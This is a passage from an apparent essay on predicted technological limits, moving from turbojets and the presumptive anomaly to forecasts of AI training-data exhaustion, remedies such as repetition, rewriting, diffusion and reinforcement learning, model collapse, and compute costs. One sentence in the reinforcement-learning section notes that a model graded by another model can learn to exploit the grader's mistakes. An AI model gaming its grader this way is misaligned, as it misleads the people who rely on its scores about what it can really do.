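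The turbofan's replacement of the turbojet fits the idea of a presumptive anomaly much less well. The turbojet's high fuel consumption and noise were functional failures, because airlines were already paying for the fuel and hearing complaints about the noise. The turbofan also brought back the propeller's principle of moving a large mass of air at a modest speed. Its intake slows the air before it reaches the blades, so the fan can work at flight speeds where an open propeller loses efficiency. The theory of the 1920s correctly predicted that loss of efficiency in open propellers, but it did not show that a pure jet was the best replacement.

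### The turbojet and the five conditions

The turbojet meets all five conditions to some degree, but it met them at different times.

| Condition | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Independent theory | Met by 1925 | Experiments with projectiles and blade sections did not depend on the trend in aircraft speeds. |
| Stated point of failure | Partly met | From 1935 engineers could calculate where a given blade would begin to lose efficiency, but better blades moved that point. |
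| Demand beyond that point | Met late | Air forces wanted such speeds by the late 1930s, and airlines began to pay for them in the 1950s. |
| Calculated alternative | Met conditionally by 1935 | Whittle's figures depended on compressor and turbine efficiencies that he had not yet achieved. |
| Commitment on that basis | Partly met from 1936 | Falk and Heinkel paid for engines, but there is little evidence that propeller losses were the inventors' main reason. |

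Messerschmitt used the predicted failure to argue against a new piston engine, but only after the inventors had started work. Whittle argued for the turbojet partly because piston engines lose power at altitude. On a strict reading, the turbojet therefore only partly meets the fifth condition, even though Constant built his concept around this example.

The presumptive anomaly is best at explaining why work on turbojets started so early, especially if we include the second half of Constant's definition, the expectation that a different system would do much better. Without a calculation like this, it is hard to see why anyone would have paid for a turbojet in 1936, when piston aircraft were improving rapidly. The anomaly also helps explain why fighter designers did not return to propellers after the war. It explains much less about how many engines Germany built in 1944, why Warden changed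 the B-52 in October 1948, or why airlines bought jets when they did.

Gas turbines would probably have replaced large piston engines even if propellers had worked perfectly at every speed, as the success of the Viscount, a fairly slow turboprop, suggests. Compressibility mainly affected what the turbine would drive. Turbines could still drive propellers on short routes, but for airliners cruising at Mach 0.8, manufacturers chose the jet and then the enclosed fan.

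## Data exhaustion as a predicted limit of deep learning

The most detailed prediction of a limit to deep learning concerns its supply of text. Language models have improved largely because developers trained bigger networks on more text, and people have written only a finite amount. Since 2022, researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in the field, have forecast when data exhaustion will occur, which is the point at which training sets would need as much human text as exists in usable form. They estimate how much text there is, project how fast training sets will grow, and find the year in which the two amounts would be equal.

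### Counting the text

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) estimated how much text people have produced in digital form and how much of the high-quality text that developers preferred exists. Nobody had measured the total directly, so they combined five rough estimates. One assumed that each internet user writes 10,000 to 100,000 words a year, which gave about 2,000 trillion words in total. Another multiplied the number of web pages that search engines index by a typical page length, which gave about 220 trillion.

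The combined estimate was 740 trillion words, with a 90 per cent interval from 69 trillion to 71,000 trillion. They thought that a single rich company such as Google could very likely get 100 trillion words, and all technology companies together 1,000 trillion. To reach 10,000 trillion, someone would have to record private messages, phone calls and video meetings worldwide.

For high-quality text, they looked at what developers had chosen for three well-documented training sets. About half of each consisted of web pages and other material from internet users, much of it filtered for quality. Most of the rest was books, scientific papers, computer code and news. They could estimate the supply of three of these:

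- books, 0.6 to 1.8 trillion words
- papers, 0.6 to 1 trillion words
- public code, 0.3 to 4.2 trillion words

They assumed that books, papers and code would make up 30 to 50 per cent of a good training set, which put the whole stock at about 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion. But this method tied the estimate for web text to the estimates for everything else. A shortage of books therefore lowered the estimate for web text too, although the web contains far more text than all books combined.

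### The first forecast

In October 2022 the largest training set had about 2 trillion words, and the size of such sets had been doubling every 15.8 months. Villalobos and colleagues extended this trend and made a second projection from training compute. Training compute is about six times the product of parameters and tokens, and the scaling laws of the time indicated that developers should increase parameters and tokens in the same proportion. The best size for a training set therefore grows with the square root of compute, so a developer with a hundred times the compute needs ten times the text.

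The supply was growing much more slowly, by about 7 per cent a year for all text and 4 to 5 per cent for high-quality text. If these trends continued, demand would eventually exceed supply. The table gives the predicted dates, along with the revised dates from 2024.

| Forecast | Text counted | Central date | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, from past growth | High-quality | 2024 | 2023–2025 (90%) |
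| 2022, from compute | High-quality | 2024 | 2023–2025 (90%) |
| 2022, from past growth | All | 2032 | 2028–2039 (90%) |
| 2022, from compute | All | 2040 | 2034–2048 (90%) |
| 2024, both methods combined | Usable public text, allowing for repetition | 2028 | 2026–2032 (80%) |

The first date was almost exactly right as a forecast of how fast developers' demand for text would grow. In April 2024 Meta released Llama 3, which it had trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 0.8 words per token, that is about 12 trillion words, more than the central estimate for all the high-quality text in existence. But nothing went wrong with the training, so the forecast had underestimated how much text developers could use.

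### The 2024 revision

In the 2024 revision of *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues put the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. They started by estimating the size of Google's index. If a word appears on one page in a thousand in a large sample of the web, and Google reports 250 million pages that contain it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. They repeated this with 100 words of different frequencies and got a median of 250 billion pages, with a 95 per cent interval of 100 to 1,200 billion.

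At about 2,000 tokens a page, 250 billion pages contain 500 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues adjusted this figure down because much web text is too poor or repetitive to be useful, and up because a model can learn from the same good text several times. If a fifth of the text were usable and each token counted three times, for example, the adjusted total would be 300 trillion.

Both adjustments reflected research published since the first version. One group had found that carefully filtered web pages could produce better models than collections of books and papers, so the amount of web text no longer had to stay in proportion to the rest. This made the estimate of the high-quality stock about five times as large. Another group had found that models could train on the same text several times without learning much less from it, which multiplied the estimate by another two to five.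 Together the changes raise the original stock from about 10 trillion tokens to 100 to 250 trillion, close to the new central figure.

### How long a stock lasts

If a training set has *D* tokens and grows by a factor *g* each year, it matches a fixed stock of *S* tokens after

t = ln(S/D) / ln(g) years.

Training sets had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year, according to the 2024 estimate. With *S* at 300 trillion and *D* at 15 trillion, the stock is 20 times the training set, and *t* is 2.996/0.875, or about 3.4 years. Counting from the release of Llama 3, training sets would match the stock in September 2027. The central date in the full forecast is 2028, probably because it also includes a projection from compute.

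Doubling the stock of data delays exhaustion by only ln(2)/ln(2.4), or about 0.8, years. The table shows how the result depends on the stock and the growth rate. The slower growth rate is roughly the one used in the 2022 version.

| Usable stock | Growth of 2.4 times a year | Growth of 1.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens | 2.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 300 trillion | 3.4 years | 5.6 years |
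| 600 trillion | 4.2 years | 7.0 years |
| 1,000 trillion | 4.8 years | 7.9 years |

A tenfold uncertainty about the stock therefore moves the date by only 2.6 years at the faster rate. The thirtyfold increase between the two versions, from 10 to 300 trillion tokens, delays the date by 3.9 years, which accounts for nearly all of the change from 2024 to 2028. A forecaster can be badly wrong about the amount of text and still give a reasonable date if growth continues at the same pace.

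Private text would not help for long either. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed platforms such as Facebook hold roughly 1,000 trillion tokens and messaging apps about as much again. Adding both to a high estimate for the public web gives 3,000 trillion tokens and delays exhaustion by about a year and a half. They counted an average message of 5.66 words as 4.5 tokens when it should be about 7, but correcting this would move the date by less than three months. They also doubted that anyone would use this text on a large scale, because doing so would violate people's privacy and invite lawsuits, and because competing companies control different parts of it.

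Developers may also use up the stock of text sooner than the compute projection suggests. A model makes the best use of training compute at about 20 tokens of text per parameter. But a company that expects many users has a reason to overtrain, which means training a smaller model on more text, because a smaller model costs less to run. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 used 214 training tokens per parameter, about 11 times the compute-optimal ratio.

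For a given amount of compute, raising the ratio by a factor *k* increases the text needed by √*k*. A fivefold increase in the ratio takes 2.2 times as much text, and a hundredfold increase takes ten times as much. By the formula above, these increases should bring the crossing forward by about 0.9 and 2.6 years, respectively. Villalobos and colleagues used a more elaborate model of developers' costs and revenues and reached similar dates, 2027 and 2025.

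### What happens when the text runs out

The year in which the curves meet is often read as the year in which models stop improving. The scaling law introduced earlier gives a different picture:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ.

Once the number of tokens, *D*, can no longer grow, the third term is constant. More compute can still reduce the second term by making the model larger, but the error cannot fall below *E* + *B*/*D*ᵇ.

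Suppose for simplicity that *a* and *b* are both 0.3. The second and third terms are then equal when a developer divides compute optimally between parameters and text. Their sum, the part of the error that training can remove, is proportional to compute to the power −0.15. Villalobos and colleagues use about the same exponent. The table compares two developers who start from the same balanced model, one of whom has run out of text.

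| Compute | Removable error left, fixed text | Removable error left, unlimited text |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 100% | 100% |
| 10 times | 75% | 71% |
| 100 times | 63% | 50% |
| 1,000 times | 56% | 35% |
| No limit | 50% | 0% |

The shortage of text hardly matters over the first tenfold increase in compute. After that, additional compute brings smaller and smaller gains. Even an infinitely large model would only halve the removable error, which a developer with unlimited text could do with about 100 times the compute (2^(1/0.15)).

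Villalobos and colleagues reached the same factor of 100 with fitted constants and a fixed stock of 300 trillion tokens. They estimated that developers would need 100 to 1,000 times more compute to get this gain, which would allow slower progress for another three to six years before a plateau. Their colleague Tamay Besiroglu similarly told PBS that without more data "you can't really scale up your models efficiently anymore".

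The formula may still be too optimistic about large models, because it treats the effects of parameters and text as separate. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters repeatedly on fixed sets of 100 to 400 million tokens. Cutting the text from 400 to 100 million tokens raised the error more in larger models, whereas separate effects would raise it by the same amount at every size. A formula that links parameters and text fitted much better, both on the paper's own data and on another group's.

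On this evidence, training larger models on a fixed stock of text would help less than the table suggests. The experiments used ratios of parameters to text that are relevant to the forecast, but their largest text set was 750,000 times smaller than 300 trillion tokens, and nobody has tested whether the pattern holds at that size.

In the 2024 revision, Villalobos and colleagues expected training on ever more public human text to end within a decade, but thought models would probably continue to improve. They wrote that developers would need new methods to sustain progress beyond 2030 and expected the search for them to succeed, naming synthetic data, other kinds of data and more efficient learning.

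### "Peak data"

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and formerly its chief scientist, brought the argument to a wider audience in a December 2024 talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. According to the technology news site The Decoder, he said that computing power was still growing through better hardware, better algorithms and larger data centres, but that data was not, because "we have but one internet". He called this "peak data" and compared training data to fossil fuel. McKay's *Ilya Sutskever Signals the End of Current AI Training Methods* reports that Sutskever concluded pretraining in its existing form would end.

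The comparison with fuel is only partly right, because burning oil destroys it, while developers can train on the same text as often as they like. Oil production falls after its peak, but a training set of 300 trillion tokens would still be available for the next model. Developers run out of text that their models have not been trained on.

As reported, Sutskever's talk gave no estimate of the stock of data and no date for its exhaustion, so it added little to the earlier calculation except his authority. His authority carried some weight because he had helped develop the method whose end he was predicting. He suggested three ways forward: synthetic data, systems that act more independently, and more computing power when a model answers a question.

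Sutskever repeated the argument in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: "At some point though, pre-training will run out of data." But he said that Google, judging by posts on Twitter, seemed to have found a way to get more out of pretraining for its Gemini models. He divided recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and thought the field was returning to research, now with very large computers. He doubted that making everything a hundred times bigger would transform what the models could do.

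By then his main concern had shifted from the supply of text to what he thought was the most fundamental problem, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they need far more examples and apply what they learn less reliably. A teenager, by contrast, can learn to drive in about ten hours. In Constant's terms this poor generalization is a functional failure, because anyone can observe it in existing models, and it would remain even if the supply of text were unlimited. It also suggests that the shortage of text is a limit of the present method rather than of learning in general, since people learn a language from a tiny fraction of the words in a model's training data.

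### Training sets since 2024

Developers disclosed much larger training sets in 2025. Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models, and Meta reported about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. Both appeared in April 2025, a year after Llama 3. Growth of 2.4 times a year from Llama 3's training set would have given 36 trillion tokens by then. But Alibaba's total included material written by earlier Qwen models, and Meta's included images and video, so human text grew more slowly than the totals suggest.

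If the trend had continued, the largest training set would have reached about 134 trillion tokens by October 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep the size of their training sets secret, so outsiders can't easily check whether anyone has trained on that much. But the published figures were well below even the low estimate of the stock, 100 trillion tokens, so they don't fit the most extreme version of the forecast, in which heavy overtraining uses up the stock by 2025.

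Researchers were still using the 2024 estimate of the stock in 2026. Xu and colleagues cite it as a reason to study training on limited text. *The End of AI Exponentiation* (Kebande, 2026) lists peak data first among the obstacles to continued growth but does not recalculate the stock.

### The forecast and the first three conditions

The projection only partly meets the first condition, independent theory. The raw count of text is independent, because the number of pages in Google's index does not depend on how well language models perform. But the usable stock also depends on how well filtering and repetition work, which researchers learn by training language models. When they learned more about both, the estimate rose thirtyfold in two years. By comparison, better propeller blades raised the tip speed at which losses began but did not change the speed of sound.

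The growth of training sets is extrapolated from a trend. Predicting when aircraft would approach the speed of sound also required extrapolation, but separate research on fast-moving air showed what would happen to a propeller at that speed, and a wrong date would not have changed that result. For language models, the only quantitative account of what happens when text runs out is a scaling law, which is itself a summary of the trend. Xu and colleagues found that the usual form of the law fits poorly in the conditions that matter here.

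The projection does better on the second condition, a stated point of failure, because it gives a quantity of text, a range of dates and an amount of compute. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that the stock was enough to train a balanced model with 5 × 10²⁸ operations, about 8,000 times what the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 needed, and expected developers to reach that level in 2028. Such figures can be proved wrong, as those in the 2022 version were. But they mark the point where the supply of new text ends, and the technology does not fail there. According to the scaling law, it gradually becomes more expensive to improve.

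Whether the third condition, demand beyond that point, is met depends on what one thinks users want. Air forces wanted speed, which compressibility limited. Text is an input, closer to an aircraft's fuel than to its speed. Users don't want a model trained on 300 trillion tokens for its own sake, and developers will want more text only as long as it is a good way to make better models. Sutskever told Patel that companies liked scaling up pretraining because it was a very low-risk way to invest, which is a reason to expect demand for more text wherever it is available. The condition is met if users want models better than any that developers can make from the existing stock of text, and how good those models can be depends on how much more developers can learn to get out of it.

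## How training has been extended past the supply of human text

Developers who run short of new text can train on the same text repeatedly, have models write additional text, or let models learn from the results of their own attempts. Researchers usually measure the benefit by estimating how much extra human text would have given the same improvement. Most of their experiments used small models and deliberately limited the text, because at that size they could also train a comparison model on as much fresh text as they needed.

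### Repeating the same text

An epoch is one complete pass through the training text. In 2023 a group that trained models of up to 9 billion parameters found that four epochs gave almost the same result as four times as much fresh text. The group also fitted a formula in which each repetition is worth a little less than the one before. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, give it in this form:

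effective text = U × [1 + r(1 − e^(−(E − 1)/r))],

where *U* is the number of different tokens, *E* the number of epochs and *r* a constant, about 15 for ordinary language models. Four epochs are then worth 3.7 times the original text, 16 epochs are worth 10.5 times, and no number of epochs is worth more than 16 times.

The formula leaves out overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 passes over the same text and compared each with a model of the same size trained only on fresh text. Repetition made the model worse in about a quarter of the cases where they could also compare it with a single pass over the same text.

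A second epoch was worth 87 to 102 per cent as much as fresh text, but the value fell with further epochs. The repeated tokens were on average worth half as much as fresh ones after about

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 epochs,

where *D* is the total number of training tokens, including repeats, and *N* the number of parameters. This gives 5.5 epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and 10.6 at 300. At those points, repetition has made the text worth about 3.3 and 5.8 times as much. Companies that overtrain small models can therefore repeat their text more often than the old rule of four epochs suggests.

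Larger models overfit sooner on the same amount of text. When Chai and Xiong fixed the amount at a billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It adds an overfitting penalty to the scaling law, and the penalty rises faster than the ratio of model size to amount of text.

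Chai and Xiong calculated that the best model for half a billion tokens would have 164 million parameters and train for 5.3 epochs. Within the range they tested, any additional compute would make the model worse. This is a stricter limit than the gradual slowdown the usual scaling law predicts, but they used the same training settings throughout.

### Stronger regularisation

Regularisation means any change to training that discourages memorisation. The most common kind in language models is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, so that a parameter stays large only if many examples keep increasing it. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models on only 200 million tokens. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million. When they raised the weight decay to as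 much as 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, larger models were better again at every size they tested. The error followed

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

with *N* in billions, so even an infinitely large model would not get below 3.43.

Kim and colleagues got a lower error by ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each had an error below the 3.43 that the formula gives for a single infinite model. They estimated that with unlimited compute, the best combination of large models and ensembling would need 5.17 times less text than the standard method. That figure compares two extrapolated limits, so no developer could get the whole gain in practice. But the researchers also trained a single model of 300 million parameters to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's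 advantage.

Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, studied the same problem with limited compute. On 100 million tokens, earlier recommendations gave their lowest error, 3.35, at about 10¹⁹ operations, and using more compute made the error worse. They measured the best settings for 110 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of epochs. The best weight decay increased with both model size and repetition, rising by about 58 per cent when the number of epochs doubled. With these settings and ensembling, the error kept falling and was below 3.20 at 10²⁰ operations. At least part of the limit that Chai and Xiong found therefore came from the training settings rather than the text.

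Training with strong weight decay can be improved further. Xu and colleagues trained models on each passage twice, once as written and once with random tokens hidden. This required more compute but worked as well as having about 1.3 times as much text. The gain was larger for models with about a billion parameters than for one with 72 million.

### Diffusion language models

An ordinary, or autoregressive, language model predicts each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model instead predicts hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. In training, a program hides a random share of the tokens in a passage, from almost none to all of them, and the model predicts the hidden ones. To write new text, the model starts with every position hidden and fills them in over several steps. Each epoch hides different tokens, so the model gets a new prediction task from the same passage.

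Prabhudesai and colleagues trained 100 autoregressive models and 100 diffusion models, with 7 million to 2.5 billion parameters, on 25 to 100 million tokens. The autoregressive models learned faster at first but then overfitted. On 100 million tokens, they did best after 50 epochs, while the diffusion models did best after 500. The group also fitted the formula for effective text to the diffusion models and found that *r* was about 500 instead of 15, which makes 100 epochs worth about as much as one epoch on 91 times as much distinct text.

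In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the same crossover at a larger scale. They trained a diffusion model and an autoregressive model, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on 10 billion tokens of Python code. The diffusion model overtook the autoregressive one over about 150 epochs. The crossover came later when the text was more plentiful or better, so a developer with a large stock of text would need more compute to reach it.

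The group then fitted a scaling law to more than 20,000 training runs. According to Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, a diffusion model of 10 billion parameters could train on a trillion tokens for about 1,100 epochs before overfitting. They warn that their formula tends to give too many epochs and too small a model, and a trillion tokens is about four times the size of the largest data set they mention. In a single epoch, diffusion models also need two to five times as much text as autoregressive models for the same compute, so diffusion models are a poor choice until text is scarce and compute is plentiful.

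The comparison with autoregressive models was also less fair than it seemed. Prabhudesai and colleagues had used a weight decay of 0.1 for both types, which is too low for an autoregressive model that repeats its text many times. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with models of 257 million parameters on 100 million tokens:

| Weight decay | Autoregressive error | Diffusion error |
|---|---|---|
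| Usual (0.1) | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

The diffusion figures are upper bounds, so the small difference in the second row does not show that diffusion is worse. But most of diffusion's advantage disappeared, and the result was similar at 140 and 664 million parameters. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* also attributes the gain mainly to randomly hiding tokens. The 2025 paper reports that autoregressive models with suitable regularisation can do as well or better. Diffusion is thus one good way to prevent overfitting, but developers can get much of its benefit without changing how their models generate text.

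### Rewriting human text

Synthetic data can repeat the content of existing text. In the most common method, a model rewrites a human document in another form, such as a tutorial, a table or a list of questions and answers. For example, a sentence saying that the Delphi method originated in American military work in the 1950s can become a question about its origin with a short answer. The facts stay the same, but a model trained on both versions has to predict them from different contexts.

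In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve the rewriting models. A rewriter earned a higher reward if its text was well written, faithful to the source, and likely to teach the model in training something new. When that model stopped improving, they retrained the rewriters and produced a new set of texts.

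They tested this on models of 400 million, 1.1 billion and 2 billion parameters, each with a tenth of the text it would normally need. Rewriting the text was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much fresh text as simply repeating it. The two larger models did better than models trained on the full amount of human text. However, the rewriters started from an existing model trained on a separate, much larger collection. The reward for faithfulness was meant to exclude that outside knowledge, but some of it may still have influenced the results.

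Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, tested rewriting with less outside help. They gave each model 5 billion tokens of educational web text and a rewriter of the same size. They first trained the rewriter on that text alone, then used another model's rewrites of 1,000 documents to teach it to follow instructions. They tested four model sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, and included the compute used for rewriting in the total.

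At every model size, the best mixture of original and rewritten text outperformed the original text alone. For the largest model, the best share of rewritten text rose from 13 per cent when there was enough compute for three epochs to 71 per cent when there was enough for 24. The rewriter had hardly any additional information, so the gain must have come mostly from using the same information more thoroughly. But the models trained without rewrites began to overfit after only three epochs. Kim and colleagues had repeated their text eight times for a model of 1.4 billion parameters, even though they had less than a tenth as much text per parameter. Stronger regularisation might therefore reduce the advantage of rewriting.

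The same group studied a developer with plenty of human text but limited compute, using an existing model of 1.7 billion parameters to do the rewriting. The best share for general web text rose from under 10 per cent at 3 × 10¹⁸ operations to 32 per cent at 10²². One reason is that rewriting adds proportionally less compute when the new model is larger. By the group's accounting, rewriting takes four operations per token for each of the rewriter's parameters, and training takes six for each of the new model's. Rewriting a token therefore adds two thirds to the compute needed to train on it if the two models are the same size, but only about 5 per cent if the new model has 22 billion parameters and the rewriter has 1.7 billion.

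The group trained the 22-billion-parameter model to check the prediction, and the model's error was within 1.1 per cent of the forecast. It had a lower error than its rewriter on 10 of 16 collections of text, although the rewriter was slightly better on average. The result contradicts an earlier scaling law, which predicted that paraphrases would stop helping models above 7 billion parameters. For mathematics and code, the best share of paraphrased text eventually reached 100 per cent. Roberts and colleagues think this was because the rewriter had trained on better mathematical texts and code than the new model's human text contained, so the new model was partly learning from that material through the paraphrases.

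### Model collapse

Synthetic text can also make models worse. Model collapse is the gradual loss of quality and variety when each generation of models trains on the output of the one before. The loss can begin with rare words. If a model uses a word on average once in a million words, there is a 37 per cent chance that a million-word sample of its output will not contain it. A model trained only on that sample cannot learn the word, and neither can later models trained only on its output.

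The same thing happens to a bell curve. Suppose someone draws 100 numbers from one, calculates their average and variance, and draws the next 100 from a curve with those values. The usual estimate of the variance is on average 1 per cent too low each time, so after 100 rounds about 37 per cent of the original variance is left. *The Deterministic Horizon*, a 2026 thesis, proves a related result, that the minimum expected damage grows at first with the square of the number of generations.

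In both examples, the new data completely replaces the old. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, but also cites a proof that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable. According to research summarised in *SynthSentry* (2026), adding each generation's output to the human text instead of replacing that text can also prevent collapse, as can using only output that has passed a reliable check. Developers who keep their original collections of human text can therefore avoid the worst case.

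Some theoretical work is more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports a result called strong model collapse, in which as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The theory concerns synthetic data that differs systematically from real data, whereas rewrites take most of their content from human documents, which may explain why training on 32 per cent rewrites still produced a gain. The scaling law that Roberts and colleagues fitted includes a similar effect, because its minimum error depends on the share of rewrites. For general web text, the best share levels off at about 32 per cent however much compute is available.

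Developers control their own rewriting, but not what other people publish. As language models write more web pages, new collections of supposedly human text will contain model output that nobody has checked or labelled. Roberts and colleagues reduced this problem by using only pages collected before 2023.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program checks each one, for example by comparing the answer with a known result or by running code against tests. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make successful solutions more likely. People still have to supply the problems and checks, but don't have to write out the solutions.

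In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported applying reinforcement learning, without any worked solutions written by people, to a model that had already trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The model had 671 billion parameters, far more than the models in the experiments on repetition and rewriting. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school pupils, rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

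The method works only if the model sometimes succeeds. Suppose it makes 16 attempts at each problem, and training compares them with one another. If it has a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, at least one attempt will succeed 81 per cent of the time. With a 1 per cent chance this falls to 15 per cent, and with a chance of one in 10,000 it is about 0.2 per cent. When all 16 attempts fail, there is no success to compare with the failures, so the model learns nothing from that problem. Pretraining on human text usually makes the first successes likely enough.

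Reinforcement learning also gets little information from each attempt. A result of right or wrong contains at most one bit, even if the solution is thousands of tokens long, whereas pretraining gets information from every token. In October 2025 researchers at Meta and several universities published experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of processor time. As compute increased, performance rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off at a ceiling that depended on the training method. They could predict a run's later results quite well from its early part. Pretraining scaling laws also include a minimum error, but reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems can reach its limit much sooner.

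It is less clear how far the gains spread. In 2025 researchers at Tsinghua University compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models solved more problems when given hundreds of attempts. This suggests that training mostly made the models more reliable at things they could already do occasionally. Another 2025 comparison, led by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, was more favourable to reinforcement learning. Models that learned only mathematics this way kept or improved their abilities in other subjects, while models that learned by copying worked solutions often lost some of them.

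Those other subjects still had tests with known answers. For an essay or a business plan, developers often use another model to grade the work, and the model being trained can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. The evidence that reinforcement learning helps is therefore strongest on tasks whose results are easy to check reliably.

### Learning from deployment

A model in use receives questions, documents and results that were not in its training text. *Experience Scaling* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested a system in which Llama 3 turned earlier interactions into short notes, stored them in a database, and consulted them when answering new questions. On unseen school biology questions, accuracy was 4.6 per cent higher with the notes than without them.

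This is weak evidence for a new source of training data. The test used about 60 multiple-choice questions, all written by people, and the difference was about three questions. The system also stored its notes outside the network, whose parameters did not change. Performance declined as the notes accumulated. Combining similar notes stopped the decline, but it made results worse in college biology. The experiment shows that stored experience can help a model with related questions, but not that it can replace text in pretraining.

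### How far the methods stretch the supply

The gains in the following table come from different comparisons, so multiplying them together would be a mistake.

| Method | Gain in effective text | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition with usual settings (Chai and Xiong) | 3.3 to 5.8 times, compared with one epoch | 23–361 million |
| Strong weight decay and ensembling (Kim and colleagues) | 5.17 times, compared with ordinary repetition and assuming unlimited compute | 150 million–1.4 billion |
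| Hidden tokens (Xu and colleagues) | 1.3 times, in addition to strong weight decay | 72 million–1.4 billion |
| Diffusion (Prabhudesai and colleagues) | about 91 times at 100 epochs, compared with one epoch | 7 million–2.5 billion |
| Rewriting with rewards (Yu and Xiong) | 3.4 to 5.2 times, compared with ordinary repetition | 400 million–2 billion |

Nobody has expressed the gains from reinforcement learning or deployment in this way. The forecast of 300 trillion usable tokens already allowed for several epochs, so ordinary repetition does not add to it. A further fivefold gain would postpone exhaustion by about 1.8 years if training sets kept growing 2.4-fold a year. The gain might differ at full scale, since even the 10 billion tokens of Python code were only a 30,000th of the estimated stock.

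### Supercharger or turboprop

Repetition, regularisation and rewriting resemble the supercharger because they let developers get more from an existing design that is short of one input. Strong weight decay is perhaps closer to high-octane fuel, which let engines run at a higher boost without detonation. Diffusion is a bigger change because the model no longer generates text from left to right. However, it can use almost the same network, and strong regularisation gives ordinary models much of the same benefit.

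Reinforcement learning is more like the turboprop, which replaced the piston engine but kept the propeller. Reinforcement learning keeps the neural network but replaces the human text it learns from. Whether this is still the same paradigm depends on how important one considers each part.

Reinforcement learning can be seen as an extension of deep learning. It uses much the same network and changes the parameters in much the same way, and the same companies use it as a later stage of training. It also depends on pretraining for its first successes, and the Tsinghua results suggest that it mainly brings out abilities the model already gained in pretraining. If so, a shortage of human text would still matter, because reinforcement learning would have less to improve in a weaker pretrained model.

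The other reading is that learning from experience is the start of a different paradigm. David Silver and Richard Sutton, leading reinforcement learning researchers, argued for this in an April 2025 essay. They expected systems to learn mainly from their own interactions and eventually go beyond what people know. The best precedent is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go in 2017 by playing against itself, without human games. It beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and a program can play millions of games cheaply. Most tasks people give language models have none of these advantages.

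The evidence so far fits the first reading better, because reinforcement learning for language models still starts with a network trained on trillions of words of human text. A system that reached similar general ability with little or no human text would be strong evidence for the second reading.

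## Predicted limits of compute and of returns to scale

Even with enough text, developers might become unable to pay for more training compute, or find that it improves their models too little to be worth the money. Researchers have predicted both. They gave dates for their forecasts about money and chips, and several of those dates have passed. Most of the arguments about returns to scale, which depend on how error falls as compute grows, have no dates.

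### Thompson and colleagues' projection

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues collected 1,058 papers on tasks such as recognising objects in photographs, answering questions and translating, and compared the error of published models with the compute they used. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, compute rose with about the ninth power of performance, so halving the error took about 2⁹, or 512, times as much compute. The 95 per cent interval for the exponent ran from 7 to 13.9.

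Thompson and colleagues also had a theoretical reason to expect the compute needed to rise steeply as error falls. A network with more parameters than training examples has to grow with its data, so compute rises at least with the square of the number of examples. Statistical error falls at best in inverse proportion to the square root of that number, so halving it takes at least four times the data and 16 times the compute. Real models needed far more compute than this minimum, which they took as a sign that large gains in efficiency were possible.

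The best ImageNet model in the projection had an error rate of 11.5 per cent and cost about $1 million to train. "The Computational Limits of Deep Learning" estimated that an error rate of 5 per cent would take 100,000 times the compute and cost about $100 billion. If compute rises with the ninth power of the reduction in error, the increase is only 2.3⁹, or about 1,800 times, and the cost is near $2 billion. The larger estimate matches a cruder measure of compute, the capacity of the hardware multiplied by its running time, which rose with roughly the fourteenth power. An exponential formula that fitted the data about equally well gave a cost of 10¹⁹ dollars, so past results were a very poor guide to the cost.

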